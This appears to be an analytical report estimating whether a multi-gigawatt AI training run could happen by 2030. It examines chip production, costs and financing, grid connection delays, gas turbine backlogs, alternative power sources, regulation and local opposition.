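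TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Installation can then take from a few weeks to three months. For a run to reach full power on the last day of 2030, TSMC might have to make the run's last dies by June.

### Delays to new chips and racks

Rack supply can also delay a project. Introl, a data center services company, reports in its blog post *GB200 NVL72 Deployment* that analysts cut their forecast for 2025 GB200 rack shipments from 50,000 to 80,000 down to 25,000 to 35,000. A 4 GW run on GB200s would need about 20,000 racks, most of the reduced forecast. The same run on Rubin would need about 12,000 to 13,000.

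Rubin may be following a similar course. Nvidia describes the Rubin rack as "now in full production", and the first chips have shipped. But Nvidia had not recorded any sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. The next rack design, Kyber, connects 576 GPUs of a later version, Rubin Ultra. Nvidia is preparing Kyber together with data centers that distribute power as 800-volt direct current, so a developer may have to change its buildings' electrical design as well as its racks. The Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic dies on top of each other, which no Nvidia chip does yet.

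A delay of this kind affects a run's computation more than its power draw. If Feynman arrived a year late, a developer with a finished 4 GW site could fill it with Rubin chips and still draw 4 GW, although the model would get less training. A developer that wanted a fixed amount of computation would need more power with Rubin chips. The larger danger for a 2030 run is that a fault delays the new chip after TSMC and the memory makers have moved their production lines to it, leaving too few old chips to replace it.

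### The run compared with world supply

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Running them all would take about 30 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI, close to the peak demand of New York State. A 4 GW run would have used 13 percent of these chips.

The share of a single year's chip output that the run would use in 2030 depends on how fast output grows. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of those 20 million H100-equivalents were new. At around 1.2 kilowatts each, they needed 16 GW. The computing power sold per quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since chips also become about 40 percent more efficient each year, the power needed to run each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold annually. At that rate, the chips sold in 2026 would need about 29 GW. The table shows how that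 figure could change in later years.

| Power of chips sold per year after 2026 | Chips sold in 2030 | Share used by a 4 GW run |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 14 GW | 28% |
| Stays the same | 29 GW | 14% |
| Grows 30% a year | 83 GW | 5% |
| Keeps growing 80% a year | 300 GW | 1.3% |

The last row is not realistic, because EPRI expects only a little over 100 GW of AI data centers worldwide by 2030. The first row roughly matches EPRI's forecast, since going from 30 to 100 GW in five years means adding 14 GW a year. Chip sales in 2026 are already about twice that, so either the forecast is too low or many chips will have to wait for power.

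A developer also doesn't need to buy all the chips in one year. If sales stopped growing after 2026, a company that bought a tenth of the world's output would have 4 GW of chips in about 17 months. It could also use chips it already owned, if they were suitable for training.

### Checking the 2024 chip forecast

In its 2024 study of the limits on scaling, Epoch AI projected that about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. It assumed that production of AI processor dies would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, that one laboratory would own 10 to 40 percent of the world's chips, and that the laboratory could use about 80 percent of its share for training.

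Production has since exceeded the study's assumptions. The study cited projections that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million, including the similar H200, according to Epoch AI's later sales data. The study forecast that TSMC would package 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. TSMC reached 35,000 to 40,000, then nearly doubled that in 2025.

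If a developer has a quarter of the world's chips and uses 80 percent of them in one run, the world needs 500 million H100-equivalents for that run to have 100 million. If the world adds about 33 million in 2026, two and a half times as many as in 2025, it will have a little over 50 million at the end of the year. The total would pass 500 million in 2029 if sales of computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and in early 2030 if they grew 1.8-fold a year. If the chips sold each year drew as much electricity in total as those sold in 2026, and only efficiency improved, the world would have about 380 million by the end of 2030. The largest run could then use 76 million, which is still well within the range.

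The 80 percent assumption is the weak point here, as it was in the study's power estimate. If the largest run gets 20 percent of a developer's chips, as in the middle case of the earlier fleet calculation, a world total of 500 million would give it 25 million. Those chips would draw about 7 GW at the efficiency the study expects for 2030. Chip production therefore looks sufficient for a 3 or 4 GW run, even if the run gets a much smaller share of the developer's chips than the study assumed.

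### China

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it could probably power a multi-gigawatt run more easily. But US export rules keep the most advanced chips, memory and manufacturing equipment out of China. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Ten percent of the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 would be 3 GW for the whole country.

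Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger, at 0.88 million H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which first shipped in 2022. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version with slower memory, designed for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's text.

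Memory is the main obstacle. Huawei has relied on Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, it would reach only about 11 percent.

Slow chips are less of an obstacle to reaching a given power level than to training a good model. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has a rated power of 700 watts, so 3 GW would supply 1.7 to 2.1 million of them. That is more than Huawei's output for 2026, but Huawei might be able to make that many by 2030 as Chinese memory production grows. Such a run would do much less computation than an American run of the same power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents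 and 170 MW of IT power. GB200 systems with the same IT power would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Imports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At around 1,500 watts each, the chips would draw 4.5 GW. A Chinese developer would still have to gather two thirds of them for a 3 GW run, and these older chips need several times as much power as the newest American ones to do the same training. The first 3 GW run is therefore much more likely to be American, unless the Chinese government concentrates the country's chips in a single project.

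### The cost of a gigawatt

Published figures for the cost of a gigawatt range from about $10 billion to $50 billion, mostly because they cover different things.

| What the figure covers | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 GPUs alone | $12 billion |
| Loans for five data center buildings for Anthropic | $11 billion |
| Debt for Anthropic's TPU systems | up to $34.5 billion |
| Huawei's Horinger site, with its chips | $38 billion |
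| Average implied by a McKinsey projection | $45 billion |
| Upper estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang | $50 billion |

The first row multiplies a price of about $40,000 per GPU by 290,000 GPUs, the number a gigawatt can power. Complete systems cost far more because they also include processors, memory, racks, switches and cables. The second row covers the buildings without any computers and counts only borrowed money, so the full cost is higher. Those loans range from about $8 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, depending on the site.

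The last two rows come from The Information, a technology news outlet. It reports that McKinsey expects demand for data centers to reach 156 GW by 2030 and that meeting it could take nearly $7 trillion, or about $45 billion per gigawatt. Huang's figure is the most a gigawatt might cost, and he benefits if customers expect to spend a lot. Adding the second and third rows gives a separate estimate of about $45 billion, so $45 to $50 billion is a reasonable estimate for a developer that buys from outside suppliers.

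The second and fourth rows are also per gigawatt of IT power. If the $45 billion is too, a gigawatt of facility power costs at most $38 billion at a PUE of 1.2 or more.

Google and Amazon can pay much less for their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays its suppliers about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. A gigawatt of either chip costs $3 to $5 billion, compared with $12 billion for Nvidia's. These prices exclude the cost of designing the chips, and an outside customer such as Anthropic has to pay more. Horinger, by contrast, has an ordinary cost per gigawatt but costs about twice as much per unit of computing as a site with GB200s.

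### The cost of the cluster and of the run

At $45 billion per gigawatt, a 4 GW cluster costs $180 billion, about $138 billion for the computing systems and $42 billion for the buildings. The developer can also use the cluster for other work, so a run's cost should include only the value the cluster loses during that run. If the systems last five years and the buildings ten, the cluster loses about $32 billion of value a year. A 100-day run therefore costs $9 billion, or 5 percent of the original price.

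The chips' lifetime is the most uncertain number here. If competition made them worthless after three years, the run would cost $14 billion, and interest at 6 percent would add $3 billion. With a five-year lifetime, the total would be about $12 billion, close to the $13 billion it would cost to rent the same capacity at the price OpenAI paid in 2025.

Few companies could justify spending $180 billion on one model, but a company that has already built 4 GW or more of capacity to serve its users can train on that capacity for about $12 billion plus lost sales. It could borrow chips from inference or train at a new site before opening it to customers. Either way, investors' funding for the cluster depends on how much they expect people to pay for AI.

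### Who pays for the cluster

Anthropic's recent deals are a good test of investors' willingness to pay. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, the company announced a plan to spend $50 billion on computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

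The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. Lenders led by the investment firm Apollo funded a company created for the deal, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the racks. The chip company Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has also promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't protect, pays 8.5 percent.

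The buildings are financed in a similar way. Developers borrowed $15.2 billion to build five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites for Anthropic's use, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In both cases, investors supply most of the cash, and a larger company that profits from the project takes on much of the risk.

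A 4 GW cluster would need about four times as much money for its systems, or $138 billion. Repaying that over five years at 6 percent interest would cost about $33 billion a year, before rent and electricity. Anthropic's revenue passed an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, so the payments would have taken most of it. The company could afford them only if the cluster earned money for most of the year. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm, intend to finance more than 20 GW for AI developers in this way by 2028, but they have yet to raise most of the money.

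A 4 GW cluster costs less than a fifth of what the industry already invests in AI each year. That capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI. At $45 to $50 billion per gigawatt, it pays for 20 to 22 GW. The estimate from chip sales was higher, at 29 GW, partly because Google and Amazon pay less for their own chips.

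Further growth will depend more on borrowing. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If AI revenue disappointed investors, borrowing to cover the difference would cost these companies more. Broadcom's and Google's guarantees would also lose value in a general downturn, since their own businesses depend on the same spending.

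### Will longer lead times slow scaling?

Larger projects take longer to produce results even if money is available, and Epoch AI argues that this will slow the growth of computing. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would be too expensive. They are more likely to fund an expansion of about tenfold and see whether the resulting products make money before deciding on the next step. Each step also takes longer than the last. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large data center takes one to three years. An investment of around $30 billion requires upgrades to chip factories, which take about two years, and an investment of $300 billion requires new factories, which take four to five.

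Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. At the time of that estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, and that total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. OpenAI's computing would reach $180 billion, the cost of a 4 GW cluster, in late 2028 without any delay, but with the delay it might not do so until 2030 or later. The largest run could use only part of that computing.

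So far, spending has grown much faster than this. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing fourfold a year. If OpenAI has 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, as outside forecasters expect, its computing will have cost $225 to $300 billion at $45 to $50 billion per gigawatt. Part of the difference is that the $15 billion starting point was a minimum and probably too low. But growth in spending also sped up, when under the argument it should have slowed down.

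Construction times haven't lengthened as expected either. One example in the argument was Meta's Hyperion data center, which was then due in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. By 2026 Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have almost 1.7 GW of IT power in January 2028.

Financing has shortened the wait between investment steps. Anthropic's lenders will release their money in about 16 stages over little more than a year, as the racks arrive, but they agreed to the whole sum before seeing what the first racks would earn. The sudden increase in revenue also gave investors evidence about returns much sooner than a multi-year building project would have.

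The argument applies better to chip manufacturing. Memory makers can't meet demand in 2026 because they would have had to order equipment and start building around two years earlier. New production lines that customers pay for now will mostly start adding supply in 2028. A chip factory that takes four to five years would already have to be under way to supply a run in 2030. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has also slowed, from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown within the later period.

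Lead times therefore cast more doubt on forecasts of 10 or 16 GW than on a 3 or 4 GW run. If a financial crisis cut AI spending to half its 2026 level from the start of 2027, the industry would still add about 10 GW a year, or 40 GW by the end of 2030. A developer with 5 GW at the end of 2026 and a fifth of the new capacity would then have about 13 GW, and a 4 GW run would use less than a third of that. The developer would have enough chips for the run, but after such a crisis it might need to use them to earn money instead.

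## Bringing several gigawatts to one site

A developer with enough chips for a 3 or 4 GW run still needs a site that can power them. According to Epoch AI, the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". At the end of 2026, a site of 3 to 5 GW still looks possible by 2030, but mainly for developers that have already ordered turbines and transformers or reached an agreement with a utility. A developer starting from scratch would probably be too late to get large gas turbines, so it would have to rely on smaller generators, a utility with spare equipment, or several sites.

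### What a utility has to do first

High-voltage lines carry electricity from power plants to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local use. A new 4 GW user could overload any of this equipment, so engineers have to check the grid before connecting the user. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), engineers first simulate the grid at peak demand with the new project added and estimate the cost of any upgrades. If the applicant accepts that cost, the engineers work out the physical connection and give a second estimate. The applicant then signs an agreement, and the utility starts building.

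Engineers often have to repeat these studies. Each study assumes that the utility will build the upgrades for projects ahead in the queue, so when one of those projects drops out, the results for projects behind it may no longer hold. In an extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. At that price per megawatt, upgrades for a 4 GW site would cost about $1.6 billion. That is less than 1 percent of the price of the cluster, so the delay is a bigger problem for an AI developer than the bill.

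Construction can take longer than the studies. If one large transformer handles 500 MW, a 4 GW site needs eight of them plus spares. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the research institute NYU DRI, reports that the wait for a transformer was 24 to 30 months before the AI boom and is now four or five years. A transformer ordered in December 2026 might therefore not arrive until December 2030 or later. Utilities and large developers can avoid the wait only if they have transformers in stock or already on order.

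The region also needs enough power plants. PJM runs the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet the demand it projected. But according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), new data centers take several years to reach full load, and their actual peak is usually well below the announced capacity. A utility can count on that less if the site is for a single 3 GW run, because nearly all the chips have to work at the same time.

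### How long the wait is

Epoch AI wrote in its 2025 study of distributed training that grid connection requests above 200 MW take over 55 months. The figure appears to come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025), an annual survey of requests to connect power plants to the grid. For plants that started operating in 2024, the median time from request to operation was 55 months. For plants of 200 MW or more that opened between 2010 and 2024, it was 56 months.

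Data centers wait in a separate queue, so these figures don't directly describe them. The 55 months include construction as well as paperwork. In a smaller sample, plants that opened in 2024 started operating a median of 35 months after signing a connection agreement.

The wait for power plants has since grown. The laboratory's July 2026 edition, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, puts the time from request to operation at more than five years for plants completed in 2025. Reaching a signed agreement alone took well over three years. The wait may be easing for plants still in the queue. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026, and grid operators in Texas, California and the central United States signed agreements for record amounts of new capacity in 2025.

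No similar national figure exists for data centers, but individual cases suggest they can connect much faster. xAI's first Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024. In 2025, EPRI expected it to draw 300 MW by that fall. A 4 GW site would need more than ten times as much, and PJM says its studies alone take about two years.

### How much one line can carry

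The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States have two circuits at 765 kilovolts and carry about 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. A 4 GW site would use more than half of that. Grid operators also have to plan for the failure of a circuit. If each circuit carries half the power, losing one leaves 3 to 3.5 GW, less than the site needs.

Transmission capacity limits where a developer can build more than it limits the size of a site. A campus can connect to several lines or sit beside the plants that supply it, and a short line can carry more power than a long one. Larger lines are also possible, since some direct-current lines abroad carry more than 10 GW. Texas regulators approved the state's first 765-kilovolt lines in 2025. But such lines take years to build, so a site for 2030 mostly has to use lines that already exist or are well under way.

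### Existing plants with spare capacity

Many gas plants run only when demand is high. Of the plants like this that Epoch AI found in the eastern United States, Rock Springs in Maryland had the most spare capacity, about 0.8 GW. It generates only 2 percent of the electricity it could in a year. A data center next to such a plant could use its existing generators and power lines.

No single plant on the list could supply a 3 GW run. The five with the most spare capacity have 3.1 GW between them, and the top seven have 4.1 GW. These plants are in several states, so a developer using them would have to spread the run over distant sites. They also exist to serve the local grid at its busiest hours, when the data center would have to cut its demand or find other power. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be ready to provide so much capacity, and uses them to indicate how much spare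 power the surrounding areas have.

### Gas turbines and engines on site

A developer can avoid much of the wait by building its own power plant. While xAI waited for a larger grid connection in Memphis, it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centers are considering off-grid power, either to start sooner or to improve reliability. Most developers see off-grid power as temporary, because grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable.

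On-site generation becomes harder at several gigawatts, mainly because of the amount of fuel needed. A simple gas turbine turns about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 4 GW would take roughly 0.8 billion cubic feet of gas a day, enough to fill much of a large pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

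The wait for large turbines has also grown quickly. Three companies make most of them. The table shows their order books, which Jaffe (2026), a writer for the energy training company EUCI, reported in August.

| Maker | Order book |
|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW |

GE Vernova's 116 GW consists of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, which are booked places in the production schedule. The total was 62 GW at the end of September 2025, and the company expected it to reach at least 125 GW by the end of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). GE Vernova was on track to make turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, and plans 24 GW for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030. Orders continued in the fall, though the headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests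 growth was slowing.

### How many turbines a 4 GW site needs

If a large turbine produces 400 MW on a hot day, ten would supply 4 GW only if none ever stopped. If one turbine is always out for maintenance and each of the others is broken 3 percent of the time, independently of the rest, the binomial distribution gives the probability that too many are broken at once.

| Turbines | Total capacity | Time below 4 GW |
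|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.8 GW | 360 hours a year |
| 13 | 5.2 GW | 42 hours a year |
| 14 | 5.6 GW | 4 hours a year |

A site without a grid connection would therefore need about 14 large turbines to run almost without interruption. If a site with 13 fell below 4 GW, it would usually be only one turbine short, so the developer could slow the chips by about a tenth or use batteries. The developer could also schedule maintenance between runs. But the calculation leaves out failures that stop every turbine at once, such as a break in the gas pipeline. A grid connection or stored fuel would protect against such failures better than more turbines would.

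Adding steam turbines that use the exhaust heat would raise each unit's output to about 600 MW. Ten such units would fall short for about 17 hours a year and use about a third less fuel, but would take longer to build.

The 14 turbines would be about 5 percent of GE Vernova's order book, so the problem is getting a place near the front of the queue. The next table gives estimates of when GE Vernova would start to deliver a new order, assuming that it fills orders in sequence, makes 3 GW a quarter until mid-2026, and then follows its expansion plan. The figure of 80 GW for the order book at the end of 2025 comes from Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*.

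| Date of order | Capacity ahead of it | First delivery |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 62 GW | Late 2028 |
| December 2025 | 80 GW | August 2029 |
| March 2026 | 100 GW | June 2030 |
| June 2026 | 116 GW | Early 2031 |

Jaffe likewise reports that GE Vernova's deliveries now extend into 2031. If installation and testing take a year, turbines for a 2030 site have to arrive by the end of 2029, so the developer would have had to order them by about February 2026. But a developer may take over another customer's reservation or pay more for earlier delivery. Many of the reservations may also belong to data center projects, so the site's turbines could already be in the order book.

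Smaller machines are a more realistic choice for a developer that hasn't ordered yet. GE Vernova sold 61 turbines derived from aircraft engines in the second quarter of 2026. A 4 GW site would need around 92 such turbines of 50 MW each, including spares. Their total capacity would be lower than that of 14 large turbines, because each failure removes less power and the site needs less spare capacity. Gas engines of 10 to 20 MW would also work, but the site would need hundreds of them. Small machines generally burn more fuel than a large plant with steam turbines, and the developer still has to get an air permit for all of them.

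### Solar power, batteries and nuclear reactors

Solar panels avoid the wait for turbines and the need for a pipeline, but a site that runs day and night needs panels rated at several times its power draw. In a sunny place such as Texas, panels produce about 20 percent of their rated power on average, so supplying a steady 4 GW would take 20 GW of panels. It would also take about 72 gigawatt-hours of batteries to store 18 hours of electricity. At an assumed $1 per watt for the solar plant and $200 per kilowatt-hour for the batteries, this would cost about $34 billion, a fifth of the price of the cluster.

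Twenty gigawatts of solar would have 40 times the capacity of Bellefield 2, a 500 MW solar and battery plant in California that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) lists among projects planned for 2026. At around six acres per megawatt, it would cover almost 190 square miles. Eighteen hours of storage can't cover a cloudy week, so the site would also need gas generators or a grid connection. For 2030, solar is more useful for reducing the gas a site burns than for supplying all its power.

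New nuclear reactors will almost certainly come too late. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten years each to build and together cost more than $30 billion for 2.2 GW. At the end of 2024, only about 5 GW of nuclear capacity was waiting to connect to the US grid. Developers can buy power from existing reactors, but those already supply other customers, so unless replacement plants are built, the grid will have less spare capacity.

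The table compares the ways to power a 4 GW site. The gas estimate assumes 5.6 GW of turbines at $2,500 per kilowatt, and the nuclear estimate is scaled up from the Vogtle plant.

| Route | Size | Lead time from late 2026 | Cost for 4 GW | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | About 1 GW readily, more with upgrades | One to five years | $3.5 billion a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | Late transformers, lines or power plants |
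| Existing plants | Up to 0.8 GW each | About two years, to build the data center | Similar to grid power | Plants needed at peak hours |
| Large gas turbines | 0.4 GW each | Five years or more | $14 billion plus fuel | Order book, pipeline, air permit |
| Solar and batteries | Typically up to 0.5 GW per plant | Perhaps two to three years off-grid | $34 billion | Land and long cloudy periods |
| New reactors | 1.1 GW each | About ten years | $55 billion | Construction delays |

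A developer will probably combine several of these routes, for example 2 GW from the grid, 1.5 GW from on-site gas and enough batteries to cover short failures. Each part is much easier to get than 4 GW from one source.

### Three sites

Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and Hyperion get their power in different ways. Some dates below are approximate because, without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete.

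| Site | Planned power | Main source of power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.5 GW of IT power by February 2027 | Gas turbines, with batteries and the grid | 1.2 GW of IT power in November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW by 2026 | On-site gas at first, then the grid | 0.3 GW in April 2026 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | More than 2 GW | New utility gas plants | 1.7 GW of IT power expected in January 2028 |

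xAI has built fastest, taking Colossus 2 past 1 GW of IT power in less than two years. Much of the site's electricity comes from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI applied for an air permit for 41 of them. At the older Memphis site, the company had already faced a lawsuit for running more than 400 MW of turbines without permits, according to a news report that EPRI cites. xAI gained time by installing turbines before the permits and grid connection were complete. Regulators are less likely to overlook a plant three times as large.

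Stargate Abilene is the first site of OpenAI's data center program. EPRI's 2025 white paper reports a plan for 1.2 GW and 400,000 GPUs by 2026. The builder, Crusoe, planned to generate power on site until the site could rely on the grid. According to Epoch AI, only a quarter of the planned power was operating by April 2026, leaving 0.9 GW to add that year. That was ambitious but not impossible, since Colossus 2 added 0.7 GW of IT power in eight months. Across the whole Stargate program, more than 9 GW is planned at seven US sites by 2029. That averages about 1.3 GW per site, less than half of what a 3 GW run at a single site would need.

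Meta's Hyperion campus relies on its utility, Entergy, to build new plants. In August 2025, Louisiana regulators allowed Entergy to build three gas plants for the project, with a total capacity of about 2.3 GW. Entergy planned to finish two in late 2028 and the third in 2029. Epoch AI expects the data center to have most of its computing in January 2028, before any of these plants is due. Meta will need to draw power from elsewhere on the grid, use temporary generators or open the data center more slowly. The three plants would also be too small for a 3 GW training run, so Meta would need more generation to do one at Hyperion.

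### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build the grid to meet demand in the few busiest hours of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 percent of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center that can reduce its demand in the busiest hours could therefore connect without new power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of this flexible demand the US grid could accept. Epoch AI summarizes the result as 76 GW, if the new users cut their power for the equivalent of 22 hours a year.

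Twenty-two hours is 0.25 percent of a year. If the cuts fell evenly over the year, a 100-day run would lose about six hours. In the worst case, all 22 hours would fall during the run and make it 0.9 percent longer. For a 4 GW run that costs $12 billion, that idle time would cost about $110 million. If each cut lasted two hours and restarting took another half hour each time, the worst-case loss would rise to 27.5 hours.

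A developer would pay this to start sooner. At the $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year that OpenAI paid in 2025, going without 4 GW of computing for a month costs $4.8 billion, more than 40 times the cost of the idle chips. Developers could also reduce the loss by lowering the power limit of every chip instead of stopping some, since speed falls more slowly than power, or by continuing to train on backup generators. Much of this equipment already exists. In July 2026, data centers drawing 3.9 GW on PJM's grid switched to their own generators at once (PJM, 2026), but the switch was unplanned and disturbed the grid.

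Cuts may be harder to accept for inference than for training, because customers notice them immediately. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* argues that faster connections and cheaper electricity are worth having even if AI services might be slower and less reliable on very hot days. A developer that trains and serves users on the same campus could pause training first to keep its customers' service running.

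The 76 GW is a national total, so 4 GW may not be available at a particular site, where the local lines and substations still have to be large enough. The number of hours when a site must cut its grid use also grows quickly once the spare capacity fills up, and other developers will want to use the same spare hours. For a single early project, however, 4 GW is only about 5 percent of the estimated spare capacity. xAI's older Memphis site already works in a similar way, using grid power at quiet times and on-site generators at peak times.

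### The rules for connecting large users

In the United States, states regulate local utilities, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. In June 2026 FERC found that the main grid operators' rules for connecting large users appeared inadequate, and ordered them to justify or change those rules. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The orders fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

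Five grid operators answered in November with proposals that include faster studies, connections for users that can reduce their demand, and rules for data centers that bring their own power plants (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has also approved a service from SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, that lets large users connect without a guarantee of power at all times.

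Under its proposal, PJM would study new power plants and large users together and cut the study time from two years to one. Applicants would have to show earlier that they have money and a real project, which should remove speculative requests. PJM (2026) also proposes an interim service for data centers that agree to limit their use of the grid while the utility builds upgrades. PJM has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

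A one-year study that began right after the decision would finish in March 2028. If construction then took 35 months, the median for power plants that opened in 2024, the full connection would be ready in February 2031. A data center might need less construction than a power plant, but a faster study alone probably isn't enough for a 2030 run. The interim service could matter more, since it would let a site start before the upgrades are complete. In the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, also expects flexible customers to get power first.

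The plan may not survive in its present form. In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan, which would have cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC said the earlier plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues that the new proposal would slow connections instead of speeding them up. The association's members have a stake in the outcome because they want power soon, but he may be right, since a combined queue could let delays on one project spread to others.

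Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT, and FERC has little authority over it. New power plants connect faster there because ERCOT lets them operate before the network can always carry their full output. But demand is growing faster than new plants connect. By October 2025, data centers totaling 143.5 GW had asked to connect, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW. Most of them will never open, since developers often apply in several places for the same project.

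Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, is meant to filter these requests. New users of 75 MW or more must pay for studies, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and show that they have a suitable site. Those that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. A developer that wants to supply a data center from an existing power plant needs state approval, which makes that route slower. These rules do not prevent a 4 GW site, and they may help a serious developer because fewer speculative requests will be ahead of it in the queue.

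### Local opposition

Towns and counties can also stop a project, even if the grid operator approves it. Some have imposed moratoria on new data centers, and *Week in Review* from Faster, Please! lists a report on lawsuits challenging these moratoria as unconstitutional. People near a site may object to noise, water use, exhaust from gas turbines or the prospect of higher electricity bills. PJM's cost of securing enough generating capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and PJM says the shortage of new plants is driving up prices.

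Large campuses bring enough tax revenue and investment that some states compete for them, and EPRI finds that developers are moving beyond traditional data center regions to places with more power, more land and faster permits. But a 4 GW site with its own gas plant is a much bigger target for a lawsuit, and a court that blocks the plant can stop the whole run. Opposition will probably move the first multi-gigawatt sites to remote or welcoming areas more often than it prevents them, because a developer needs only one or two suitable places.

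### Will power delay AI?

Many people in the industry consider electricity the main limit on AI. Works in Progress quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who expects power to limit every future data center, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that the United States would need at least 50 GW for AI by 2028 and wasn't equipped for such growth. These companies would benefit from faster permits and cheaper power, but they know their own projects best.

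Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Ho, Edelman and colleagues, December 2025) argues the opposite, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Two months earlier, Epoch AI's study of distributed training had described power as a major challenge but unlikely to slow AI much, because a developer that can't get enough power at one site can spread training across several.

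Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A comment under the forum post *Actually power plants may be an AI training bottleneck* puts the industrial price in Texas at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a gigawatt costs $0.9 billion a year, or 6 percent of the $14.5 billion that OpenAI paid for a gigawatt of computing. If the price doubled, computing would cost only 6 percent more. Speed is also worth far more than efficiency. Spending $14 billion on 14 turbines would pay for itself if it brought a 4 GW site online three months earlier. AI developers can therefore outbid most other buyers of turbines, transformers and land.

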